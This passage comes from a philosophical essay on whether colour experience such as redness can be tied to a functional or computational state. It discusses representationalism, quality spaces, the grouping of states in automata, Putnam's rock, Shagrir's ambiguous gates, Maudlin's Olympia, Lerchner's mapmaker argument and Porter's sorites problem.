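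However, this C isn't purely computational. Whether a state tracks red depends on the person's surroundings and perhaps on their evolutionary history, so two molecule-for-molecule duplicates could experience different qualities, as Dretske accepts. Their brains would carry out the same computations, so the computation alone would not determine whether they experienced redness. Sydney Shoemaker and Chalmers defend versions of representationalism on which such duplicates always experience the same qualities.

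Adam Pautz argues against tracking accounts without relying on unusual surroundings. Maxwell and Twin Maxwell live on different planets and have brains that evolved differently. Each has a visual state that tracks the same surface, which we would call red. Maxwell groups it with orange things, while Twin Maxwell, whose brain processes the signal differently, groups it with green things. It seems that the surface looks different to them, but a tracking account implies that it looks the same. Pautz stipulates that Twin Maxwell's eyes and brain are working just as they evolved to, which is meant to rule out the reply that he isn't seeing under optimal conditions. A defender of tracking accounts can still reject the intuition that the surface looks different to the two men, but would then have to treat how they group colours as irrelevant to how the colours look.

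### Reddish green

In 1983 Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida reported a way to make people see a colour that is both reddish and greenish, which doesn't happen in ordinary viewing. They showed observers a red stripe beside a green one and used an eye tracker to keep the border between them fixed on the retina. A border held still this way fades, and colour spreads over where it was. Some observers saw patterns of red and green dots or patches, but others reported a single colour that was reddish and greenish at once.

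In 2003, Fiona Macpherson based an objection to representationalism on reports of seeing reddish green. On a tracking account, a state represents reddish green only if reddish-green surfaces would cause it under optimal conditions. No such surfaces seem to exist, so the state has nothing to track. A hallucinated tomato is much easier to explain, because the same kind of state tracks real red things on other occasions.

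Macpherson considered two replies and rejected both. One is that objects could have these colours even if people don't normally see them. The other is that reddish green is a combination: the visual system represents red and green at the same place, and each representation tracks its own surfaces. The combined content may be impossible, but that alone isn't a serious objection, because people who have just watched a waterfall see the rocks beside it as moving and yet staying where they are. The combination reply also needs separate representations of red and green somewhere in the brain. The early opponent cells don't provide them, although later stages might.

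A third reply is that the reports may be inaccurate. In 2006, Po-Jang Hsieh and Peter Tse used fading to make colours blend, and their observers described ordinary intermediate colours. But Vincent Billock and colleagues had obtained reports of reddish green in 2001, after matching the brightness of the red and green for each observer, so the evidence is mixed. Even if the reports are accurate, a tracking account of redness alone could survive, because ordinary redness has plenty of surfaces to track. Accurate reports would still be a problem for extending the account to every colour experience, and they would suggest that the brain's own processing partly determines how things look.

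### A position in a quality space

Austen Clark and David Rosenthal start from that processing. On Rosenthal's theory, as Berger presents it, psychologists first find out which colours a creature can tell apart and which it treats as similar. This gives a quality space of colours, in which red is nearer to orange than to green. To explain these abilities, they then suppose that the creature has internal states arranged in the same way. C is the state whose position matches that of red, so it is nearer to the state for orange than to the state for green. Maxwell and Twin Maxwell no longer pose a problem, because the same surface has different positions in their spaces.

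Jesse Prinz objected that a person can see a single colour filling the whole visual field, with no other colour to compare it with. Berger replies that positions in the space depend on states the person *could* be in, so the other colours needn't be present. Reddish green has no place in a space that covers only ordinary viewing, but researchers could add a region for it if people turned out to be able to discriminate it.

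Specifying a position answers only what Berger, following Pautz, calls the quality question, not the general question of why a state is conscious at all. On Rosenthal's theory, qualities can occur unconsciously, and a state becomes conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in it. C therefore needs both a position and a condition for consciousness. Without that condition, any machine that confused colours in the same pattern as people do would have redness.

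Prinz's other, more serious objection is that probably no two people discriminate colours in exactly the same way, so no two people have exactly the same space. If positions depend on the whole space, nobody shares an experience with anyone else. Berger answers that we can map one person's space onto another's and count corresponding positions as sufficiently similar. He mentions a homeomorphism, which keeps neighbouring points together but allows any amount of stretching. That seems too permissive on its own, since one could stretch a small patch of reds until it covered most of the space. We would also need to compare distances and say how much difference to allow. The proposal is specific enough to test experimentally, and Stephen Fleming and Nicholas Shea have drawn predictions from a related one.

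### A state of a self-model

McDermott adds a condition for consciousness by making C part of a system's model of its own perception. Suppose someone takes a parked car to be grey, then realises that the light was misleading and the car is dark blue. McDermott argues that to correct the mistake, the person needs a representation of the earlier judgment in which "dark blue" can replace "grey". McDermott calls the colour terms in this representation "locked" because the person has no access to the numbers behind them. C would then be a state in which a system represents its own seeing with a locked term for red.

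Locking is common in software. A login program can compare scrambled passwords without being able to recover the originals, and nobody supposes it has experiences. So the rest of the self-model, which includes beliefs about how things seem as opposed to how they are, must account for most of the difference between such a program and a system that has experiences. This makes C hard to satisfy. McDermott holds that babies and cats can be aware of their surroundings without any phenomenal consciousness. Anyone who thinks a red toy looks some way to a baby will conclude that McDermott has named the wrong state.

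Sloman and Chrisley, who locate qualia in virtual machines, proposed in 2003 that a system could sort its own perceptual states into categories it had developed itself. Each category would get its meaning from its use inside that system, which would explain why the system couldn't tell another system what its categories were like. This private meaning would also make it hard to say when two systems were in the same state.

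### When two states count as one

*Canonical Functionalism* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) offers a general rule for identifying states, which treats two internal states as the same if no possible sequence of future inputs would make their outputs differ. The mathematics comes from automata theory, the study of abstract machines. The paper illustrates the rule with a machine that keeps track of odd and even, but the rule applies equally well to a machine that sorts berries.

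Imagine that such a machine has a gate, which is closed at first. A red berry makes it swing left and a green one makes it swing right. The machine records a red berry in one of two memory cells. To spread the wear, it changes cells when one red berry follows another. It has four states:

| State | Gate | Next state after a red berry | Next state after a green berry |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: no berry yet | closed | b | d |
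| b: red, in cell 1 | left | c | d |
| c: red, in cell 2 | left | b | d |
| d: green | right | b | d |

States b and c both put the gate on the left. If more red berries arrive, the machine alternates between b and c and the gate stays where it is. Once a green berry arrives, the machine goes to d from either state, and after that it makes no difference where it started. Since no sequence of berries can reveal whether the machine was in b or c, they count as one state. States a and d stay separate because the gate is in a different position in each. The rule is:

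$$x \sim y \iff o(\delta^*(x, w)) = o(\delta^*(y, w)) \text{ for every } w$$

Here $w$ is any finite sequence of inputs, including the empty one, $\delta^*(x, w)$ is the state the machine reaches from $x$ after that sequence, and $o$ gives the output in that state. Merging all equivalent states, and ignoring any the machine can never reach, leaves what Kanai and Ma call the canonical functional structure, which in this case has three states. They claim only that a functionalist theory should be about structures of this kind, not that any particular structure is conscious.

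The theorist still has to choose the inputs and outputs. If the machine had a light that showed which cell was in use, b and c would be different states. Kanai and Ma accept that a theory of consciousness has to justify this choice.

### Lookup tables and what happens inside

A lookup table could replace the memory cells, listing every possible sequence of berries and the right gate position for each. For sequences of up to 20 berries, the table needs $2^{21} - 1 = 2{,}097{,}151$ entries, and matching the original machine exactly would take an infinite table. The device keeps its place in the table, so each entry acts as a state. The entries for sequences that end in red all put the gate on the left and lead to the same outputs from then on, so they merge into one state. The entries for sequences that end in green also merge, and the empty sequence stays separate, which leaves the same three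 states as before.

Kanai and Ma prove that any two systems with the same outputs for every input sequence have the same canonical structure. A recurrent network, in which earlier activity feeds back to influence later activity, therefore has the same structure as a lookup table that always gives the same outputs. So does an unfolded network with those outputs, which avoids feedback by using a separate set of parts for each time step. If the recurrent network has redness, a functionalist who relies on this structure has to say the table has it too or name something the table lacks.

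Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that it may lack the right internal mechanism. They add interventions, which change something inside a system, and readouts, which measure its internal parts. Two states now count as the same only if every allowed combination of intervention and input would lead to the same readouts over time. Their example is a recurrent machine with two registers, $x$ and $y$, an input $u$ and the value of $x$ as its output:

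$$x_{t+1} = y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = x_t \oplus u_t$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise. If both registers start at 0 and every input is 0, the output stays at 0. If an experimenter holds $y$ at 1, the output changes to 1 at the next step and stays there. The experimenter would have to hold only one register in the recurrent machine, but a separate $y$ for each time step in the unfolded version. A table that stores only the outputs has no part corresponding to $y$, so there is nothing to hold or measure. All three give the same outputs when nobody interferes, but their mechanism-enriched structures differ.

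This lets a functionalist deny that the table has redness without appealing to what the table is made of. The extra detail can also separate states that ought to stay together. Erasing memory cell 1 in the berry sorter closes the gate in state b and does nothing in state c, so if that intervention is allowed, b and c become two states again. Yet it is hard to see why a choice between two memory cells should affect how anything looks. Kanai and Ma require the allowed interventions and readouts to reflect the system's own physical organisation, and they have separate criteria for when a system really carries out a computation. But they concede that one system can have several suitable descriptions at different levels of detail, and they leave open which one matters for consciousness.

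### How much detail to include

This is the problem of grain, and it affects every candidate for C. If C is coarse, the berry sorter has redness whenever a red berry has just gone by. If C is very fine, only one person in the world may ever have it. People differ in their cone cells and in which light looks purely yellow to them, and the lens of the eye yellows with age. If C includes one woman's exact colour discriminations, it excludes her neighbour and possibly the same woman at seventy. Block called the first mistake liberalism and the second chauvinism.

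Similar disagreements affect judgments about AI. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish five levels of description, from behaviour alone up to an organism together with its environment. In their illustrative calculations, the probability that current language models are capable of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how one reads the evidence and which level one thinks is critical. These numbers show the effect of assumptions and aren't measurements. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) goes further and denies that a causal description is enough at any grain. It grants Kanai that causal organisation doesn't depend on an observer, but also requires a metabolism through which the system maintains itself.

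Berger's two questions suggest a partial solution for redness. C can include a demanding condition for being conscious at all, which the berry sorter fails, and a much looser condition for the quality, such as being somewhere in the red region of a quality space. Two people could both meet the looser condition without matching exactly, since "redness" covers a family of shades. But theorists would be setting the demanding condition to exclude berry sorters and the looser one to include their own neighbours. They couldn't cite C as independent evidence that berry sorters lack redness or that their neighbours have it.

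## Deciding whether a physical system is in that state

Suppose somebody has settled on C and written out the whole table of inputs, outputs and transitions that defines it. Nobody could yet use the binding to find out whether anything has redness, because the table lists abstract states, whereas a brain or a circuit has voltages, temperatures and positions of atoms. Philosophers call the missing connection implementation. The usual definition relies on a mapping $f$, which sorts a system's physical states into groups and pairs each group with a state in the table. The system implements the table if its physical changes keep in step with the table's transitions. So if physical state $p$ leads to $p'$, and the table takes $A$ to $A'$, we need:

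$$f(p) = A \quad\text{and}\quad f(p') = A'$$

For the push-button lamp, $f$ could put every condition in which the filament glows into one group and every condition in which it is dark into the other. Once we include the mapping, the binding looks like this:

$$S \text{ has redness at } t \iff \exists f \in F\,[\,S \text{ implements the table under } f \,\land\, f(p_t) = C\,]$$

Here $p_t$ is the physical state of S at time $t$, and $F$ is the set of allowed mappings. If $F$ includes too many mappings, even rocks will count as having redness, and if it includes too few, perhaps only one person will.

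### Putnam's rock

Putnam did much to make functionalism popular, but in *Representation and Reality* (1988) he argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. An open system is one exposed to outside influences, and a finite automaton is a machine with a finite table of states, like the lamp. Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* It starts from the principle that such a system is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because light and gravity from natural clocks keep changing it slightly.

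Take an automaton that alternates between A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:03. The proof then has three steps:

1. Let $s_1$ be the collection of all the total physical states the rock passes through in the first minute. Let $s_2$ and $s_3$ be the collections for the second and third minutes. They don't overlap, because the rock never repeats a state.
2. Define physical state $a$ as "$s_1$ or $s_3$", and physical state $b$ as $s_2$.
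3. Let $f(a) = A$ and $f(b) = B$. The rock goes through $a$, $b$, $a$, so under $f$ it goes through A, B, A, as the table requires.

The method does not require a simple automaton. With more intervals, it also works for the table of a person looking at a strawberry. If that person is in C at the second step, the rock has redness from 12:01 to 12:02. Under a different grouping, the rock has greenness during the same minute.

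Putnam's proof covers only automata without inputs and outputs, so it does not show that a rock implements an automaton that takes visual input. Shagrir explains in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that Putnam responds by considering a system that does have the right inputs and outputs. By the same construction, that system implements every internal process that could connect them. Two devices that respond to berries in the same way could then never differ in their computational states, and functionalism would lose its advantage over behaviourism, which is that it takes account of what happens inside.

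John Searle reached a similar conclusion in the early 1990s. He claimed that the wall behind him implemented WordStar, a word-processing program, and more generally that syntax, the arrangement of symbols that a program manipulates, is not intrinsic to physics. A voltage has a size and effects, but on Searle's view it is a "1" only because somebody treats it as one, much as paper is money only because people accept it. Even if only one mapping fitted a machine, Searle would say that the machine contained no symbols until someone treated its states as symbols.

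A brain can be in an enormous number of exact physical states, and anyone who attributes a computational state to it is grouping many of them together. There are many ways to group them, so in *Consciousness*, Porter challenged functionalists to identify the one true grouping. If the choice is up to an observer, then what a person is thinking would seem to be up to an observer too, which is absurd.

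A commenter replied that one can correctly describe a computer starting Excel in terms of machine instructions, logic gates or electric currents. This is a fair point about different levels of description, since the coarser descriptions summarise the finer ones, but it doesn't help when two ways of grouping physical states at the same level give different computations.

### What the rock would have done

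Chalmers objects that Putnam considers only what the rock happened to do. To implement a transition from A to B, a system has to be such that *whenever* it is in a state that counts as A, it goes on to one that counts as B. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "$s_1$ or $s_3$" isn't a natural state, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule it out.

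Putnam's rock fails this in two ways, because it matches only one run of the automaton. First, if somebody had kicked the rock at 12:01, it might have ended up in a state that belongs to neither $a$ nor $b$, so even the transitions it made were not reliable. Second, if the automaton's table has a state that didn't come up in that run, Putnam hasn't said which condition of the rock corresponds to it or what the rock would do next.

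Surprisingly, Chalmers then shows that these gaps are easy to fill. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that steps reliably through a series of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays in whatever position somebody puts it in. Radioactive decay might do for the clock and a scratch for the dial. Write $[i, j]$ for clock state $i$ and dial position $j$, and take a table in which A leads to B, B leads to A, and C\* leads to A. (C\* is just a third state here, not the state for redness.)

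| Dial position | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $[1,1]$: A | $[2,1]$: B | $[3,1]$: A |
| 2 | $[1,2]$: C\* | $[2,2]$: A | $[3,2]$: B |

With the dial in position 1, the system never reaches C\*. But if the dial had been in position 2, the system would have started in C\* and moved correctly to A. Every transition is now reliable, including those that never occur in the actual run. With enough clock states and dial positions, the method works for any automaton without inputs.

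Chalmers adds a requirement about structure. In his combinatorial-state automata, a state is a list of values for separate parts, and the table specifies how the next value of each part depends on the present values of the others. A system implements such an automaton only if it has physical parts that depend on each other in the same way. With ten parts, each on or off, all ten must respond correctly to each of the 1,024 combinations, which makes 10,240 conditions. A clock and a dial don't have parts that depend on each other in this way. Chalmers concludes that very few physical systems, brains among them, implement a complex automaton of this kind.

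The philosopher Curtis Brown suggests that finite structured automata without inputs still have trivial implementations much like those Chalmers wanted to exclude. That would matter less for redness than for some other states, since a proposer can require the system to respond to light. But it is a reason to be careful about how the automaton's separate parts may correspond to physical parts. Shagrir reports a more general complaint from Matthias Scheutz that even simple systems can seem to implement very complex computations unless there are limits on how physical states may be grouped.

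### A gate that computes two things

Shagrir accepts that rocks don't implement minds, but raises a problem about ordinary electronics. He describes a gate with two inputs and one output, each of which can be low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5 volts) or high (above 5 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and otherwise middle. To treat it as a standard logic gate, with only 0 and 1, we have to group the middle range with either the high or the low range.

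| Inputs | Output | Middle counted with high | Middle counted with low |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| middle, middle | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| middle, high | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The third column describes an OR gate, whose output is 1 if at least one input is 1. The fourth describes an AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Both descriptions hold for every possible pair of inputs, not just for the pair in a single run, and both use the same parts and the same physical quantity. The gate therefore meets Chalmers's conditions for implementing both functions.

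Few people would say that a single gate has redness, but engineers could build large circuits from gates like this one. Suppose that such a circuit is in C if we count the middle range as high, and in the state for greenness if we count it as low. If both mappings belong to $F$, the formula implies that the circuit has both redness and greenness.

Shagrir describes a particularly awkward version of this problem, using another gate. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise. It is an AND gate whether middle voltages count as 0 or as 1. If both inputs are at 3 volts, which is in the middle range, the output is at about 3 volts too, so the gate is computing 0 from 0 and 0 on the first count and 1 from 1 and 1 on the second. A circuit of such gates could implement the same mind twice over, in different states, through exactly the same voltages.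 One would be experiencing a wholly red ball and the other a wholly blue one.

Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter can have more than one mind, and gives the example of a future computer running two complex AI programs. That seems less strange than Shagrir's circuit, because someone could stop one program and leave the other running, but couldn't stop one of Shagrir's minds without stopping the other. Shagrir also objects that the extra minds would be deluded and have no effects. None of this is a contradiction, since neither mind has to be aware of the other's experience. But the binding would then assign two colour experiences to one system, so it wouldn't settle which colour the system experiences.

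A functionalist who says that only the three-level description counts, because it is the most detailed, needs a reason to stop at three levels, since the gate also responds slightly differently to 3 volts and 3.1 volts. Without such a reason, the most detailed description is the gate's complete physics, and hardly anything else would share its state.

### Machinery that never moves

Chalmers's conditions concern what a system would do in other circumstances. In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), Tim Maudlin asked how that could matter to an experience somebody is having now.

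Tim Maudlin imagined a computer made of water troughs and pipes, running a program that functionalists think is enough for some experience, such as redness. A second machine, Olympia, replays just one run of the program. Its arm moves along a row of troughs that somebody has filled or emptied in advance so that the motion produces the right sequence of states. Olympia wouldn't respond to a different input as the program would, so it doesn't implement the program by Chalmers's standard.

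Maudlin then attached spare copies of the original computer. If any trough were not as expected, a copy would take over and continue correctly, so Olympia now has the right response to every input. On the actual run, all the troughs are as expected and the copies never move. But if rust jams the copies, Olympia stops meeting the conditions, even though its moving parts move exactly as before.

It's hard to believe that redness depends on whether some idle machinery has rusted. If it doesn't, then either the computation isn't enough for redness, or a system can run the computation without being ready for other inputs. The second option revives Putnam's objection about the rock. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Mark Bishop, a longstanding critic of computational theories of mind, gives up Putnam's claim that every open system implements every automaton. He defends the weaker claim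 that, over a limited time, every open system implements the sequence of states an automaton goes through on a single run. If Maudlin's opponents ignore the idle copies, they can tie redness only to that sequence.

A functionalist can reply that idle parts often make a difference to what something is. A lighting circuit with a fuse is protected against overload even if the fuse never blows, though the brightness of the bulb doesn't depend on whether the fuse would work. Maudlin's argument is persuasive to the extent that redness seems more like the brightness than the protection. Functionalists think redness is more like the protection, because they take it to be a role, and part of that role is that the person would have noticed if the strawberry had turned green. They can also agree that any change in experience requires some physical change, since the rust is a real physical difference.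 But they have to deny that it requires a change in what is physically *happening*. That position is coherent, but it makes redness depend on things that never happen.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that no restriction on $F$ could save computational functionalism, because there are no computations without someone to do the mapping. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues as follows:

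1. A physical system implements a computation only under a mapping from its physical states to abstract ones.
2. The abstract states are concepts, and concepts come from experience. Someone acquires the concept "red" by having many experiences of redness and extracting what they share. An algorithm that clusters data finds only a dense region in a space of numbers.
3. Physics doesn't supply a finite alphabet. A transistor may settle at 5 volts, which Lerchner calls discretization. Treating a whole range of voltages as the symbol "1" is a further act, alphabetization, which only an agent with concepts can perform.
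4. Computation therefore needs a mapmaker, a living and experiencing agent who forms the concepts and assigns physical tokens to them.
5. What a symbol means has no effect on the machine. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and not because anything hurts. But experiences do have effects, such as making people say that they are in pain. Since physical events have physical causes, an experience must be something physical.
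6. So consciousness comes from physics, concepts come from consciousness, and computation comes from concepts. Functionalists, who put computation before consciousness, are trying to get the mapmaker out of the map. This is the abstraction fallacy.

Lerchner supports the third and fourth steps with the example of a device that goes through a fixed sequence of voltages. The sequence can be read as a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of stock prices, depending on the key used to interpret the voltages. Nothing in the voltages makes one reading more correct than another. He thinks the same applies to analogue machines, since a clock is just moving metal until somebody pairs the angles of its hands with hours. He allows that an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of its physical constitution.

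The second step seems wrong about the states in a table. State 2 of the lamp is the condition in which the next press turns the lamp off. People need concepts to describe that condition, just as they need concepts to describe an orbit, but planets orbited before anyone had those concepts. Lerchner would presumably answer that an orbit is continuous, whereas a table has a finite list of states that nobody can find in the physics. The argument would then depend entirely on the third step.

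Lerchner points out that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, which the mapmaker ignores by counting both voltages as the same symbol. But if the next transistor does the same thing at either voltage, the difference disappears in the circuit too, whether or not anyone counts them as the same. Lerchner says that a living organism doesn't choose how to divide up its surroundings, because its metabolism filters them into discrete states directly. If physical constraints can do this in an organism without a prior mapmaker, he needs to explain why they can't in a circuit. Answering that the organism has experience and the circuit doesn't would assume what he set out to prove.

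The fifth step has a similar weakness. A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, so one could also say that pain doesn't make it fire. Lerchner answers that the experience is itself part of the organism's physical activity. A functionalist can say the same about a particular instance of C, which is also a physical condition with physical effects.

### Labels, partitions and grain

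In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), Ma and Kanai reply to both Lerchner and the older arguments. They accept that nobody's experience can depend on how an observer labels a voltage, but they think these arguments confuse the observer's interpretation of a system with the system's own organisation. Reading a certain voltage as "1" is a convention, but that voltage opens a gate, which then changes what the rest of the circuit does, regardless of how anyone labels it.

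One proposal sets two criteria that a computational property must meet for experience to depend on it. The first, C1, requires that the property stay the same when someone renames the system's variables without changing its dynamics. A triangle's angles pass a similar test, since they don't change when we swap the x-axis and the y-axis. Which side of a coin counts as heads in a bet fails it, because nothing about the coin makes one side heads.

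C2 requires that a system's variables constrain one another and that intervening to change them has effects characteristic of the mechanism. A strip made of two metals bends reliably when it gets warmer, including when an experimenter heats it, so it meets C1 and the second requirement of C2. It fails the first requirement of C2 because it has only one variable at this level of description. A recording that replays the activity of a complex network also fails C2, because if someone changes an intermediate state, the playback doesn't respond as the network would have.

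C2 also allows a property to depend on the rust in Olympia, because the version with working copies responds properly to interventions and the rusted version doesn't. Ma and Kanai therefore agree with Chalmers that unused possibilities can matter, and Maudlin's objection applies to them as well.

To show where the mapmaker argument fails, they distinguish three tiers of choices that people make in identifying a computation:

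| Tier | What someone chooses | Can the choice be wrong about the system? |
|---|---|---|
| (i) Labels | Which symbol or meaning to attach to a state | No, since any label fits equally well |
| (ii) Partitions | Where the system ends, which variables and states to distinguish, and which interventions to consider | Yes, if interventions don't have the effects the partition predicts |
| (iii) Grain | At what resolution to describe the organisation, using a measure calculated from the system's own transitions | Yes, once tier (ii) and the measure are fixed |

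The melody and stock-price readings differ only in their labels, so someone using either one will predict the same voltages after any intervention. Lerchner thinks the argument extends further, because identifying a physical state as a "readout" or a "hidden state" already takes a mapmaker. Ma and Kanai answer that this kind of choice, unlike a label, can be mistaken. A scientist who divides a brain area into the wrong units will predict effects that don't occur.

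They concede that the third tier gives an observer-independent answer only after someone has made a good choice at the second, and they don't claim that a system selects its own partition. Kanai and Ma's proposed rule for merging equivalent states has the same limit, since it depends on someone's choice of inputs and outputs.

### Regrouping the gate

Shagrir's gate is a good test of this reply because the problem it raises doesn't come from labels. By contrast, *From Maps to Metabolism* describes an ordinary gate that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. It is an AND gate if 5 volts means "true" and an OR gate if 0 volts means "true". The two groups of voltages stay the same and only their names are swapped, so no property that meets C1 can depend on whether we call this an AND gate or an OR gate.

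With the three-level gate, the groups themselves change. If the inputs are low and middle, they belong to different groups on one count and to the same group on the other. Renaming can't undo this. Connect the output of Shagrir's always-AND gate to one input of the three-level gate, which leaves three inputs for the pair:

- If we count middle with low, both gates are AND gates, and the final output is 1 in one of the eight possible cases.
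- If we count middle with high, an AND gate leads to an OR gate, and the final output is 1 in five of the eight.

Swapping the names of 0 and 1 at the output would change the number of cases from one to seven for one computation and from five to three for the other. Swapping them at an input only rearranges the eight cases, which leaves both counts unchanged. So no renaming turns either computation into the other, and both can pass C1.

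Interventions don't decide between the two partitions either. Suppose an experimenter holds the wire between the gates at middle and sets the last input to low. The output is then middle, which matches the prediction under both partitions, a 1 if middle is grouped with high and a 0 if it is grouped with low. The result of every other intervention on the levels also fits both. Ma and Kanai are right that a partition can be wrong about a system, but both partitions are right about this one.

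That leaves the third tier. One measure Ma and Kanai mention is Erik Hoel's effective information. Set the inputs at random, with every combination equally likely, and ask how many bits of information the output gives about them. For a device without noise this is

$$EI = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of output $y$. Here are the results for the single three-level gate and for the pair, going from the inputs to the final output:

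| Description | One gate | The pair |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate levels | 0.99 bits | 0.91 bits |
| Middle counted with high | 0.81 bits (OR) | 0.95 bits (AND, then OR) |
| Middle counted with low | 0.81 bits (AND) | 0.54 bits (AND, then AND) |

Effective information is highest for the single gate when we keep all three levels, and for the pair when we count middle with high. So the measure does rank the groupings, but the ranking depends on how much of the circuit we include, which is a decision at the second tier. If redness followed the grouping with the most effective information, we would need to know where the relevant system ended before we could say what it was experiencing.

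The correct way to group the voltages might depend on what the gate is connected to. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini holds that voltages belong to the same digit when the mechanism responds to them in the same way. If the output drives a buzzer that sounds above 2.5 volts, middle and high voltages have the same effect, so it makes sense to group them together. But then what the circuit computes would depend on the buzzer. Replacing it with one that sounds only above 5 volts would switch the circuit from one computation to the other, although nothing in the circuit had changed. If both buzzers were connected, both groupings would be in use, and the connections would not single out either one.

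A functionalist could accept that computations depend on connections in this way, since a causal role includes what a state does to other things. They would then have to say how much of the chain of effects redness depends on. Brains probably don't contain many parts as neatly ambiguous as this gate, and Chalmers's structural requirement excludes nearly all the mappings Putnam needed, so the gate is much less damaging than the rock would have been. But it shows that $F$ can be quite strict and still contain two mappings that disagree.

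### Intrinsic organisation that might not be experience

Bishop and Nasuto accept that causal organisation doesn't depend on an observer, but they make two objections to Kanai's version of the view in *From Maps to Metabolism*. One is that "the right causal organisation" still describes a type, which many physical systems could share. Because types are abstract, Bishop and Nasuto think a mapmaker has to decide which systems belong to the type.

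This argument would also count against Bishop and Nasuto's own view that consciousness requires "the right metabolism", since that too describes a type that many organisms share. Organisms seem to have a metabolism without anyone deciding that they do. If so, a physical system can also have a type of causal organisation without anyone deciding that it does. Some cases may be unclear, but that is a separate problem from whether membership depends on someone's decision.

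Bishop and Nasuto's other objection is better. Two systems could share a pattern of causes and effects but differ physically, and experience might depend on the physical difference. A functionalist could therefore be wrong that redness consists in a certain organisation, even if a system really has that organisation and the mapping used to identify it isn't arbitrary. Bishop and Nasuto give the example of a thermostat and a neuron, which both involve voltage changes that cause further changes, though this similarity doesn't make either of them conscious. Functionalists require far more organisation than a thermostat has, so the example is weak, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

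Ma and Kanai can accept this point, because they offer C1 and C2 only as necessary conditions and leave open whether the relevant level is chemical or computational. With a good choice of partition, their criteria could make it an objective fact that a system is in C. A separate argument would be needed to show whether the system's redness corresponds to that fact or to some fact about its chemistry.

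## Borderline physical states and how exact the binding must be

However carefully someone groups a system's physical states, a few will fall between the groups. A voltage can stop halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, and a neuron can start to fire and then stop. Engineers routinely tolerate these borderline states, but Porter thinks that anyone who binds redness to a functional state can't, because a person either has a flash of red or doesn't.

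### A thousand people and a flash of red

Suppose, Porter says, that a flash of red in someone's visual field depends on a brain process involving N copies of a certain molecule. There is no flash when N is 0 or 1, and there is one when N is 1,000. Now number 1,000 people so that person 1 has one copy taking part, person 2 has two, and so on. Does person 234 have a flash of red, and does person 569?

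The usual answer is that there is no exact threshold. Porter takes this to mean that some people in the middle neither have the experience nor lack it, which he finds absurd. He calls this difficulty the "sorites problem for functionalist theories of qualia", after the ancient puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap.

A transistor doesn't raise the same problem. It might count as 1 when it holds 1,000 electrons and as 0 when it holds none. With 569 it may not work reliably as either, but nobody has to decide which state it is "really" in, because engineers care only about how it behaves in use, and they build computers so that this hardly ever happens. Porter thinks a complete theory of redness has to cover the states that hardly ever happen too. We can set out his argument like this:

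1. What a person is experiencing doesn't depend on how anyone describes the person or what anyone uses them for.
2. So every possible physical state either comes with a flash of red or doesn't.
3. Functionalists define C by large-scale quantities, such as how many neurons are firing, and these leave some physical states on the border of C.
4. Functionalists could remove the border only by choosing an exact cut-off, and any choice would be arbitrary.
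5. The real boundary of an experience isn't arbitrary.
6. So redness isn't bound to C.

Anyone who thinks redness exists will find premise 1 hard to deny, but premise 2 doesn't obviously follow from it. Whether something is alive doesn't depend on anyone's description either, yet viruses are a borderline case. Porter would presumably say that once biologists have described everything a virus does, only the word "alive" is unsettled, whereas a full description of person 569's molecules would leave open whether they saw red. Whether it would leave this open depends on how strong the binding is. If redness is identical with C, the description leaves nothing out, and "redness" may be an unsettled word like "alive". If redness is a further property that a law connects with C, there ought to be a fact about whether it is present. The philosopher Philip Goff argues that property dualists who think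 vagueness comes from language are committed to perfectly precise psychophysical laws, so that a slight change to one particle could determine whether there is any experience at all. He finds this deeply implausible.

Porter defends premise 3 with an imaginary computer made of planets. A light probe flies towards a star. If a planet is in a certain orbit, the probe turns 180 degrees and returns to its sender, which counts as 1. Otherwise it flies straight on, which counts as 0. A turn of 179.999999 degrees would surely still count as 1 and a turn of 90 degrees wouldn't, but no angle in between is the obvious cutoff.

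One commenter replied that a computational description is meant to cover only separate groups of physical states, each matching one row of the table, and that a working computer never enters the states between them. If cosmic rays knocked a brain into one of those in-between states, the commenter said, it would most likely be inert. This seems right about how engineers use such descriptions. But the schema for a binding applies to every system at every time, including damaged brains, and the commenter allowed that some in-between states might come with experiences, so a rule that left those states out would be incomplete.

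The same commenter had a better reply to premise 4. A network is connected if a message can get from any point to any other. Some networks would split in two if a single link were cut, but every network is either connected or not, and the cut-off isn't arbitrary. C could be a structural property of this kind. In a brain, though, the links are synapses, and there is again no exact point at which a synapse becomes too weak to count as a link. Porter gives similar examples. On a neural account, two shades of red might differ only in whether 4,000 or 4,001 colour neurons fire, and a cell might count as a colour neuron if it has ten of the right receptors but not if it has nine.

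Premise 5 is plausible but not certain, since some numbers in nature, such as the mass of the electron, look arbitrary. Porter treats the arbitrariness as evidence that functionalists have the wrong sort of theory. Elsewhere he concludes only that an inexact binding is incomplete, which follows from premises 2 and 3 without the other two.

### Faint reds and uncertain reds

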